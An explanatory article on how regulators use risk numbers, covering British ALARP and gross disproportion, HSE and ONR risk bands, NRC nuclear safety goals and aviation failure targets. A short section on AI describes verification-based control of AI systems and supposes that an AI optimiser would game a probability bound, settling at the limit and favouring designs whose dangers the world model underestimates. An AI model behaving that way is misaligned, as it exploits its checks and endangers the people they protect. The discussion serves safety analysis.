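# ALARP, nuclear safety goals and aviation failure targets: risk numbers as ceilings rather than allowances

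## Risk limits and the problem of designing up to them

Regulators of dangerous technologies often set a number for the risk they will tolerate. In Britain, employers must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the regulators who enforce that duty also set a yearly chance of death above which they would not normally let an activity continue. Nuclear regulators have published safety goals that define numerically how safe is safe enough. Aviation authorities ask aircraft makers to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft has a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. A regulator who announces any of these figures also tells designers how much risk they can get away with. Where safety costs money, designers may treat the figure as an allowance to use up.

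*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people are willing to take more or less as it is. Much of the argument over risk numbers is about whether a designer who has reached the tolerable level may treat that level as acceptable.

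### How to read a risk number

Risk combines chance and consequence, so "one in a million" is meaningless unless we also know what might happen, to whom, and over what period or amount of use.

The most familiar unit is deaths per person per year, or individual risk. Engineers write one in a million as 10⁻⁶. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so a risk of 10⁻⁴ is a hundred times greater than one of 10⁻⁶. HSE compares 10⁻⁶ to the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar, which holds about a million grains. The Open University's *Communicating risk* compares it to 30 seconds in a year. These comparisons make the risk seem negligible, but if each of 60 million people bears a yearly risk of 10⁻⁶ from some product, about 60 of them will die of it every year.

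For comparison, HSE put the yearly risk of death at 1 in 10 million from lightning, 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 1,000 from work for high-risk groups in industries such as mining. It put the risk from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100. A man of 40 had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of dying within the year from any cause. HSE also warned against averaging a risk over people who aren't exposed to it. The national average risk of dying while hang-gliding might be 1 in 20 million, but that figure is useless for judging the risk to the few people who hang-glide.

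Regulators of large plants also count accidents per plant-year, or per site per year. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), for instance, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. This limit applies to the whole site, but each neighbour's risk depends partly on how often accidents happen there. Suppose a plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years on average, and one such accident in a hundred would kill a particular person living at the fence. The accident frequency is 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, and that person's individual risk is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per year.

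Aviation counts failures per flight hour. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year has a 3 × 10⁻⁶ chance of suffering the failure each year. A thousand such aircraft fly 90 million hours in thirty years, with 0.09 expected failures over that time. Much of the apparent thousandfold difference between the aviation figure and one in a million a year comes from counting by the hour instead of the year.

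### Why a cost-minimiser ends up at the limit

Take a firm that makes gas water heaters, which can kill their users with carbon monoxide. It has three designs (the figures are invented).

| Design | Cost to make | Yearly risk of death to each user |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor | £180 | 4 in a million |
| One sensor | £200 | 0.9 in a million |
| Two sensors | £204 | 0.2 in a million |

The only rule is that the yearly risk must not exceed one in a million. Buyers cannot see the difference between the designs and will not pay for it, so the firm makes the heater with one sensor.

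Spending another £4 per heater on the second sensor would have removed more than three-quarters of the remaining risk. If two people use each heater for 15 years, the sensor prevents 0.7 × 2 × 15 = 21 deaths per million heaters. At £2 million per prevented death, that benefit is worth £42 per heater. Even a firm that cares about safety might leave the sensor off, because a rival that does so can undercut it and both comply with the rule.

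Let C(r) be the cost of the cheapest design with risk r, and let L be the risk limit. The designer wants the smallest C(r) with r no greater than L. If safety costs money, C falls as r rises, so any design with risk below L can be made cheaper by letting the risk go up a little, and the designer ends up at r = L. Economists call such a limit binding. Tightening it makes the product safer, but the designer then stops at the new limit, however cheap the next improvement would be.

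The argument fails when the limit does not bind, which can happen in several ways. Safety may cost nothing or even save money. A fault that kills people may also wreck an expensive machine or bring lawsuits that cost more than fixing it, and then the cheapest design is already safer than the rule requires. There may also be few designs to choose from. The heater firm ended up at 0.9 rather than 1.0 because it had no design at 1.0, and if the options were further apart, the gap could be much wider. HSE observes in its principles for inspectors that there are often only a few ways of dealing with a given hazard, and that in many cases the best of them is already established as good practice.

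Or the limit may be loose. HSE's upper limit for workers in 2001 was a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000. The actual rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both less than a tenth of the limit. HSE itself said the limits "rarely bite". These figures are only partly reassuring, because industry averages hide the people in the most dangerous jobs. Employers also had a legal duty to do better than the limit, so we can't tell from their record what they would have done with the limit alone.

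### Three readings of the same number

What the heater firm owes depends on how the law reads "one in a million".

If the number is read as an allowance, a design complies if and only if its risk is at or below that number, so the heater with one sensor is lawful. Aircraft certification comes closest to this reading. A maker meets the numerical target by showing that a catastrophic failure condition (one expected to cause multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft) has a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour, although other rules also apply.

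Read as a ceiling, the number only sets the highest risk allowed. Below it, the firm must still fit any further safeguard worth having, which includes the second sensor. The British ALARP duty comes closest to this, since an employer below the limit may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE described the rules for radiation, asbestos and lead in almost these terms, saying that employers must do better than the fixed level and are "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable". HSE's principles for inspectors also rule out accepting a less protected option because it is significantly cheaper.

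The number can also be a stopping rule, which gives the firm a duty to take reasonable steps to reduce risk until its heaters reach one in a million. The American nuclear safety goals come closest to this, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used them to judge when a plant is safe enough for the regulator to stop asking for more. The heater firm would fit one sensor and no more, just as it would under an allowance. The two rules differ when safety is expensive. If it cost £5,000 to get a heater below one in a million, an allowance would keep the product off the market, but a stopping rule might not, because the firm may have done all that anyone could reasonably ask while its heaters were still above that level.

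Real regimes mix these readings. HSE has an upper limit that works as a ceiling, and a lower figure of one in a million a year, below which it calls the risk broadly acceptable and does not usually press for further reductions. The lower figure would be a stopping rule if HSE did not make an exception for reasonably practicable measures that are still available. Its advice on new housing near chemical plants, as of 2001, was closer to a plain cut-off. HSE advised against most developments where the yearly risk was above 10 in a million, did not object on safety grounds where it was below 1 in a million, and looked more closely at cases in between. British nuclear planning also uses a pass-or-fail number. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a formula that weights the population around a proposed reactor by distance and rejects the site if any result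 reaches one. The industry's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), works from a ceiling instead. The consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) puts a principle that no individual may bear an unacceptable risk next to another that protection must be the highest that is reasonably practicable.

### Specifications, world models and verifiers

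So far the designer has been a person or a firm. Some researchers also want to control AI systems with numerical limits, and their proposals use three terms that readers new to the field will need to know.

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do or avoid, precise enough to be checked by proof or computation. For the heater it might be "the probability that a given user dies of carbon monoxide in a year is at most 10⁻⁶". A specification like this, which limits the probability of harm to at most a small number δ, is a probability bound. Nobody can check it by looking at the heater alone, because the danger also depends on draughts, blocked flues and how often sensors fail. The world model is the mathematical description of all these factors. The verifier is the procedure that uses the world model to determine whether a proposed design meets the specification.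 *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) builds its approach to AI safety from these parts, and defines the resulting guarantee as holding with respect to the world model.

That qualification matters because a proof about a model is only as reliable as the model. In machine learning, "world model" usually means a model that a system has learned from data to predict the effects of its actions. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that good predictions alone do not show that such a model is safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that a verifier could also analyse formally, though it presents this as a research programme.

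If the heater firm tells a program to find the cheapest heater that the verifier will pass, the program will, like the cost-conscious designer, thin the metal and shrink the flue until the calculated risk is just under one in a million. Similarly, when an AI system chooses actions and caution lowers its score, the best-scoring plan that satisfies the risk bound will tend to lie at the bound.

The problem may be worse for the program. A human engineer might fit the £4 sensor out of professional habit, or from fear of having to explain its absence in court. The program fits it only if someone has written a reason to do so into its objective or specification. The program can also try far more variations than a drawing office can, which mostly closes the gaps between options that kept the firm at 0.9. And wherever the world model underestimates a danger, dangerous designs look both cheap and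 compliant, so a search for the cheapest compliant design will tend to favour them.

### What is in dispute

The argument about cost-minimisers holds for an idealised designer, but whether real designers use up the permitted risk is a factual question. HSE's fatality rates suggest that many employers stay well inside the limits, though the rates do not show how much of that margin is due to the continuing duty to reduce risk.

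People also disagree about whether to trust the estimates. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no one can test a single component for long enough to confirm a figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Analysts calculate such figures by combining other failure probabilities. If two safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁶. But the failures may not be independent. HSE pointed to experiments in which programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. This uncertainty matters when designing up to the limit. If the true risk is three times the estimate, the heater with two sensors is still under one in a million, but the heater with one sensor is far over it.

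Governments are now considering where the duty to reduce risk further should end. In March 2026, UK ministers argued in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that the nuclear sector had become too cautious about risks that were already very small, and promised an expert panel to define the terms. All the reforms are due by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), but Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late by 30 September 2026. The NRC has gone further by proposing to drop the rule that radiation exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the counterpart of ALARP in radiation protection, according to a Russian-language news report of July 2026, *Администрация Трампа предложила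 отменить требование снижать радиационное воздействие на население* (2026). The NRC said it wanted to remove needless ambiguity. Critics replied that this rule was what made operators keep cutting doses that were already below the limits.

Finally, it is unclear whether anyone can write such a duty as a formal specification. A limit is easy to formalise as r ≤ L. The duty below the limit requires a judgement about when a cost has become grossly disproportionate, and there is no simple formula for that, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. The British government said in March 2026 that it would define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry and intended to finalise any changes before the end of the year.

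## The British duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

The test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner's widow sued the mine's owner. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether the Board could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make such roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a short summary of the case, an owner who breached the duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

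Lord Justice Asquith took "reasonably practicable" to be narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and had a defence only if the sacrifice was grossly out of proportion to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. HSE reads these remarks as a bias towards safety. Under Edwards, the owner has to install a safeguard that costs £1.10 for every £1 of harm it prevents, even though an equal weighing of cost and benefit would reject it.

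The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gave almost every employer in Britain a duty in the same terms. Section 2 covers the employer's own workers, and section 3 covers anyone else the work might endanger. Edwards was a claim for compensation, but nobody can sue for breach of the general duties in the 1974 Act, so inspectors and the criminal courts enforce them. The older cases still influence how lawyers understand the phrase, according to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*.

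Under section 40 of the Act, an employer accused of breaking one of these duties must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In the earlier example, the heater firm's one-sensor design had a risk of 0.9 in a million. Under a fixed limit, a regulator who wants the firm to add a second sensor must first learn that the sensor exists and costs £4, then tighten the limit for everybody. Under a duty like this one, the firm must explain why it left the sensor off. The firm knows what sensors cost and which designs its engineers rejected, and the regulator usually doesn't. The best argument for a continuing duty is probably that the people who must say what more could be done are the ones most likely to know.

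### Three bands of risk

Neither Edwards nor the general duties in the 1974 Act put a number on the risk. Regulators added numbers later, mainly because of nuclear power. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in Suffolk, John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested how far costs might exceed benefits before the disproportion became gross. He suggested a factor of up to three for workers, and for the public a factor of about two where the risk was low and around ten where it was high. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, in the issue ONR dated October 2025, still gives inspectors his figures.

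Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable. HSE did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the same framework to the other industries HSE regulated. The framework divides individual risk into three bands.

| Yearly risk of death | Workers | Members of the public |
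|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | in between | in between |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter because somebody else imposes the risk on a plant's neighbours. ONR describes unacceptable risks as too high even for people in the most dangerous occupations, such as offshore fishing. It compares broadly acceptable risks to those of crossing the road or taking a train.

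HSE treats a risk in the middle band as tolerable only if it is kept as low as reasonably practicable, because people tolerate such a risk on the understanding that somebody is doing this. A chemical plant that exposes its nearest neighbour to a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 is below the public limit, but if the owner could cheaply halve that risk and hasn't, the plant does not meet this condition.

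The bands also have no legal force of their own, as ONR reminds inspectors in the 2014 edition of its safety assessment principles. They are mostly a policy about where inspectors should spend their time. According to ONR's 2025 guide, an operator can therefore do everything reasonably practicable and still run an unacceptable risk, which will bring it the regulator's closest attention. The guide also says that an operator whose risk is broadly acceptable can still be breaking the law if it has left out a measure it could reasonably have taken.

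A firm that designs up to the limit can refuse the fewest safety measures on grounds of cost. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards, sets a disproportion factor of at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. The factor falls to at least 1, or possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable boundary, and is a matter of professional judgement in between. A firm just inside the limit may therefore have to spend £10 to prevent £1 of harm, whereas a firm with a much safer plant might be able to stop at £2.

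The legal duty still applies at the bottom of the scale, but inspectors may not enforce it there. The heater with one sensor is already in the broadly acceptable band, yet a firm under this duty would still have to fit the cheap second sensor, though an inspector might never ask for it. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), inspectors may decide not to pursue a firm in this band if only a small reduction in risk is available, although "the legal duty to reduce risks ALARP remains".

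HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites under the major-accident regulations, went further. Its working assumption was that a firm in the broadly acceptable band needed only to follow good practice. That amounts to a disproportion factor of zero, though the firm was still supposed to consider obvious and cheap measures. HSE had withdrawn this guidance by the end of January 2026.

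The Danish Working Environment Authority (DWEA) also uses the term ALARP for offshore installations, but its *ALARP principle* explicitly does not require an operator that reaches the "generally acceptable" level to reduce the risk further. A British operator at that level might get just as little attention from its inspector, but if somebody died, it would still have to answer for leaving out a cheap safeguard.

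### How an ALARP decision proceeds

For most hazards, the inspector compares the firm's precautions with relevant good practice, without any calculation. Relevant good practice is the set of standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of case. These may come from approved codes of practice, regulators' guidance, national and international standards, or the established custom of an industry. Approved codes carry the most weight, because a court will find a firm at fault for ignoring one unless the firm shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

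Good practice is less demanding than best practice, which usually exceeds the legal minimum. HSE tells its staff not to enforce a higher standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. A precaution also does not become good practice just because every firm in an industry uses it. A new technology, or a fall in the price of an old one, can make a stricter standard reasonably practicable.

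Good practice is only the starting point where an accident could kill many people or the standards don't quite fit the plant. HSE expects the firm to go through its accident scenarios, find and follow the good practice that applies, and then look for further measures that would reduce the risk. It must adopt those that are reasonably practicable. For this last step, ONR asks nuclear operators what more could be done and why it shouldn't be done. The operator therefore has to justify leaving a measure out, and can't do so by saying that it already meets the limit.

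HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* recommends that a firm choosing a new design start with the safest practicable option. If the firm can show that this option is not reasonably practicable, it moves to the next safest, and it stops at the first one it cannot rule out. A firm minimising cost under a fixed risk limit would instead start with the cheapest design and add safeguards until the risk fell within the limit.

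Firms and inspectors then argue about what counts as a cost. A firm may include installation, training, maintenance and lost production, but not a luxury version of the safeguard or the whole cost of a shutdown it had already planned for other reasons. It must subtract any savings the measure brings. HSE ignores a firm's ability to pay because it wants firms to compete on equal terms. This partly solves the heater firm's competitive problem, since a struggling rival cannot lawfully undercut it by leaving off the sensor.

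The firm must also count any danger that the measure creates for others. If a ventilation system pumps fumes out of a workshop and into the street, the added risk to passers-by reduces the benefit. If the new danger is of a different kind, the firm must reduce it separately. Scaffolders who put up screens to protect pedestrians from falling objects may fall, so their employer must give them a safe way to do the work. If putting up the screens would still endanger the scaffolders more than it protected the pedestrians, even with both risks properly controlled, the employer should not put them up.

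### The value of preventing an explosion

When judgement alone won't settle the matter, a firm can express both the safety benefit of a measure and its cost in money. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 25-year life. One of its processes has an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

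Over 25 years, the chance of an explosion is about 25 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 4,000. For each kind of harm, HSE multiplies the number of people by a cash value (in 2003 prices) and by that chance.

| Harm | People | Value for each person | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
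| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Eliminating the explosion is therefore worth £9,283. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify spending more than that, but HSE multiplies the figure by a disproportion factor. It considers a factor above 10 unlikely, but uses 10 here because the explosion would hurt so many people, and concludes that spending up to about £93,000 might be reasonable. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

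Even someone certain to die if the explosion happened would face a yearly risk of only 1 in 100,000 from it. That is a tenth of the public limit and a hundredth of the workers' limit. If the law set only these limits and the plant had no other hazards, the company would not have to do anything more, but under ALARP it may have to spend £93,000 on reducing the risk.

Still, £93,000, or about £3,700 a year, is a small sum for a plant that could kill 20 people. When an accident is very unlikely, even ten times its expected harm may not pay for much engineering, so the gross disproportion test can be less severe than it sounds. If the explosion would also destroy equipment worth £100 million (an invented figure), preventing it would save an expected £25,000. Under the rule on savings, the company must subtract that amount from the cost of the measure before comparing the cost with £93,000.

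HSE limits how firms can use a sum like this. A firm cannot use one to reject relevant good practice unless its alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. If good practice for this process includes a £300,000 blast wall, the company has to build the wall. A cost-benefit analysis also cannot justify an intolerable risk or be the only basis for a decision. HSE's 2003 rates for discounting, which gives less weight to money in later years, also favoured safety. Firms had to discount future costs by at least 3.5% a year but future safety benefits by no more than 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer.

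The weakest input is the frequency of the explosion. Inspectors of major hazards assume that such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year, the company could have to spend £930,000. HSE regards the larger disproportion factor for larger risks as partly compensating for this imprecision. The company is also supposed to vary its inputs and check whether its conclusion still holds. If a measure fails the test by only a factor of two, but an input could be three times too low, the company has not made a convincing case for refusing the measure.

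### Two numbers for each nuclear risk

ONR uses pairs of numbers to separate the three bands. In its 2014 principles, each of nine targets has a Basic Safety Level (BSL), above which the risk is unacceptable, and a much lower Basic Safety Objective (BSO), below which it is broadly acceptable. Some targets are for radiation doses, measured in millisieverts (mSv), and others are for the chance or frequency of harm.

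| Target in the 2014 principles | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to anyone off the site | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly risk of death from accidents, for anyone on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Frequency of any single accident that could give someone on the site more than 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

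The 20 mSv and 1 mSv dose levels are also legal limits, which no ALARP argument can override. The other BSLs in the table are ONR policy. ONR's BSL for the risk of death from accidents on the site is ten times stricter than HSE's limit for workers, because most of the risk to people on British nuclear sites comes from normal operation.

ONR describes the BSO as a benchmark of modern standards. Once a plant reaches it, inspectors need not look for further improvements and can only check whether the operator's arguments are valid, since their time would be better spent on more dangerous plants. The operator, however, "is not given the option of stopping at this level" and must by law make the plant safer still if it reasonably can. An operator may also stop before reaching the BSO if going further would cost grossly more than the safety is worth.

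Once risk is below the BSO, inspectors need not seek further reductions, but the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable. The 2025 guide keeps this division, although ONR has since consulted on a new edition of the principles. The division seems a sensible way to use a limited number of inspectors, but it means that compliance below the BSO depends largely on the operator's conscience, its engineers' habits and its fear of prosecution after an accident.

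ONR also anticipates that a designer may try to meet a target by refining the calculation instead of improving the plant. Suppose an analyst estimates a risk at 1.1 in 10,000, just over the BSL, then finds better failure data and lowers the estimate to 0.9 in 10,000. ONR expects inspectors to avoid arguments over such refinements, because a small change in an estimate does not make an unsafe plant safe. They should treat the targets as approximate and take a pessimistic view of any result that only just meets one. An operator therefore has much less reason to aim for an estimate just below the limit.

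### The objection that the test is vague

A firm that wants to obey the law might reasonably complain that nobody will tell it what the law requires. Suppose the chemical company could eliminate the risk of the explosion for £50,000, a little over five times the benefit of £9,283. The company must spend the money if the disproportion factor is 10, but not if it is 3. Its engineers may disagree about which factor to use, and the company might not learn the answer until an inspector objects or a court convicts it.

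HSE admits that no court has given authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), lawyers can even question whether the word "gross" belongs in the test. The regulators also seem to disagree about how long the duty lasts. Under ONR's 2014 principles, operators should always seek improvements, however high their standards, while HSE says it is a fallacy that ALARP means continually raising standards. These positions could confuse a site manager, but they are compatible if an operator must always look for improvements and only has to adopt those that are reasonably practicable.

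Regulators mainly reply that the vague test is seldom needed, because good practice decides the great majority of cases and a written standard can be as exact as anyone likes. HSE also argues that a goal lets firms choose their own methods, which helps innovation, and that inspectors can look at the factors other people have used in comparable cases. For the nuclear industry, the government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* include one on giving people ways to get clarification or a second opinion.

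These replies are convincing for ladders and boilers but weaker for a new technology, which has little good practice to rely on and few comparable cases. Firms must then apply the test without those guides, just when they know least about the risk. British officials don't seem to think this makes the duty unworkable. *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* adopts the duty for a young industry, describes it as proportionate and draws heavily on HSE's existing guidance.

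The vagueness of "grossly disproportionate" also encourages prudent firms to leave a safety margin, though the regulators do not claim this as a benefit. Designers can't work up to it as precisely as they can to a numerical limit known in advance. The drawback is that some firms will leave far too large a margin, or spend more on paperwork than on safety.

### Reverse ALARP

A more cynical firm might choose a design because it is cheap, build it, and then hire a consultant to argue that every alternative would have been grossly disproportionate. Engineers call this "reverse ALARP". They also use the term for the argument that a firm may remove an existing safeguard because the money saved greatly exceeds the value of the extra risk. The practice is familiar enough that OGUK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written for Britain's offshore oil and gas industry, has a section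 on how to avoid it.

In Edwards, Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it before any accident happens. No general rule obliges a firm to record every design it considered, but HSE finds it difficult to see how a firm could show that its risks are ALARP without referring to the options it discarded. That is hard to do retrospectively, and a file that describes only the chosen design looks suspicious. Inspectors of major hazards may also intervene before the firm has chosen a concept, while changes are still cheap, and they can compare the proposal with other designs they know about.

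Starting with the safest option helps because a firm that starts with its own design tends to consider only additions to it. The starting point would not matter if the firm had a complete list of designs and accurate costs for each. But a company that has decided to store a tank of toxic gas will compare alarms and sprinklers, and may never cost the process that needs no tank. By the time somebody suggests that process, the plant is half built and switching has become grossly expensive.

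Regulators accept that old plants may be more dangerous than new ones, because retrofitting a safeguard often costs more than including it in a new design, the installation work may itself be risky, and the plant has fewer years left in which to benefit. This creates a difficulty, since a firm could gain by leaving a safeguard out of a new plant and later arguing that it would cost too much to add. HSE therefore holds new plants to current good practice from the start and expects them to be no riskier than the best existing plants of their kind. If fully upgrading an old plant is too expensive, HSE asks about partial upgrades.

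ONR is stricter when an operator argues that an improvement is not worth making because the plant will soon close. It will consider that argument only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. Otherwise, under the 2014 principles, the operator must assume at least ten more years of operation when it calculates the improvement's benefit. Without this rule, an operator could run a plant for twenty years while refusing the same improvement every year by claiming that the plant had only two years left.

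Removing safeguards is harder to police. Inspectors of major hazards treat it as exceptional and would want a reason, such as new evidence that a chemical is far less toxic than previously thought. Elsewhere, HSE lets an employer that has voluntarily gone beyond good practice return to it, provided that good practice is itself ALARP. Employers might be reluctant to try better safeguards if they could never remove them, but this policy means a firm can sometimes give up safety it has already achieved.

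## Nuclear safety goals that mark where regulation stops

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nearly adopted a scheme like the British one. In 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed an upper limit for each kind of risk, which no reactor could exceed, and a lower goal. The committee also wanted owners to keep reducing risk as far as was reasonably achievable. Owners would have had to spend up to $1 million to prevent each delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent each early death.

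The NRC included "as low as reasonably achievable" in its 1982 draft policy and removed it in 1983, according to its August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In the 1983 version, the NRC also told staff to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the numerical objectives, which was close to a pure stopping rule. The NRC left the cost-benefit guideline out of its final policy in 1986, but kept using the goals to decide which safety improvements it could require.

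### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

In the 1950s and 1960s, regulators had no way to calculate how likely a severe accident was. They chose hypothetical accidents that seemed bad enough to cover the real ones, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and expected designs to withstand them. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave regulators the first method for calculating the risk, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

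Analysts begin with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe, an earthquake or a loss of grid power. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches at every safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Each path ends with either a safe reactor or damage to the core, which holds the fuel.

Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year (the figures are invented). The chance that both of its emergency diesel generators fail is 0.002, and the chance that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats is 0.1. This sequence has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per year. Adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency (CDF).

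Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant, because the reactor sits inside a strong, leak-tight containment. A second stage of the analysis therefore estimates how often core damage would be accompanied by containment failure. The large early release frequency (LERF) is the frequency of accidents that release radioactive material rapidly, before the people nearby have time to leave or take shelter. If the containment fails early in 5% of the blackouts that damage the core, this sequence adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the LERF. A third stage estimates how many people would die, but most owners skip this stage because it adds more assumptions and uncertainties.

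The results can depend heavily on the analyst. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compared two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. Analysts originally calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident. After some recalculation, the estimate fell to twice as likely.

### A tenth of one per cent

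The 1986 policy sets two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

The NRC chose a ratio of 0.1% to make "significant" measurable. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

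If an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000, and of dying from cancer about 2 in 1,000, the two health objectives are:

- early death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year
- fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

Both figures are close to the one in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The NRC thought 0.1% was low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special reason to worry about the plant. It did not intend the objectives as limits, because it said a plant above 0.1% would not necessarily pose a significant risk.

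How strict a goal is also depends on whose risk is averaged. The 1983 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have diluted the risk to close neighbours with the much smaller risk to people far away. The 1986 objectives use a stricter ten-mile radius, but they still limit the average risk rather than the risk to the most exposed individual, as the committee had proposed in 1980.

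Since few owners calculate deaths, the NRC uses simpler measures that stand in for the two objectives.

| Measure | Guideline per reactor-year | Stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 10⁻⁴ | Fatal cancer objective |
| Large early release frequency | 10⁻⁵ | Early death objective |

At a large early release frequency (LERF) of 10⁻⁵ per year, a plant meets the early death objective if an average neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is no more than 1 in 20, because 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. At a core damage frequency (CDF) of 10⁻⁴ per year, it meets the cancer objective if the chance of fatal cancer after core damage is no more than 1 in 50. A hundred reactors with that CDF would have one core damage accident per century on average.

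The 1986 policy also suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it did not define "large". Staff tried for years to define it, then concluded in 1993 that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The Commission let them give up. Its advisers had said that a working figure must not be so conservative that it created "a de facto new policy". The NRC wanted its working figures to be no stricter than its goals, though a regulator looking for ways to reduce risk might have welcomed the stricter figure.

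### Adequate protection and anything beyond it

The policy statement "was not a regulation", according to an NRC staff paper from 2000. The binding standard comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires plants to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety but doesn't define the term. The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the regulations, but it can demand more when it discovers a new hazard.

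Most of the argument has been about backfits, changes the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. Under a 1970 rule, the NRC could order a backfit that gave substantial additional protection. By the 1980s the rule had critics on both sides. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. The head of the NRC's own regulatory reform task force wrote in 1985 that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars, made plants harder to run, and in some cases might have made them less safe.

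In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that added a cost test for backfits. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when deciding on a backfit. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Mikva (1987) rejected that argument but struck down the rule because it let cost influence the decision about what counted as adequate protection. He read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring the NRC to define and impose adequate protection without regard to cost. Because adequate protection is not absolute protection, the NRC may also require improvements beyond it. For these it may consider cost, and even apply a strict cost-benefit test.

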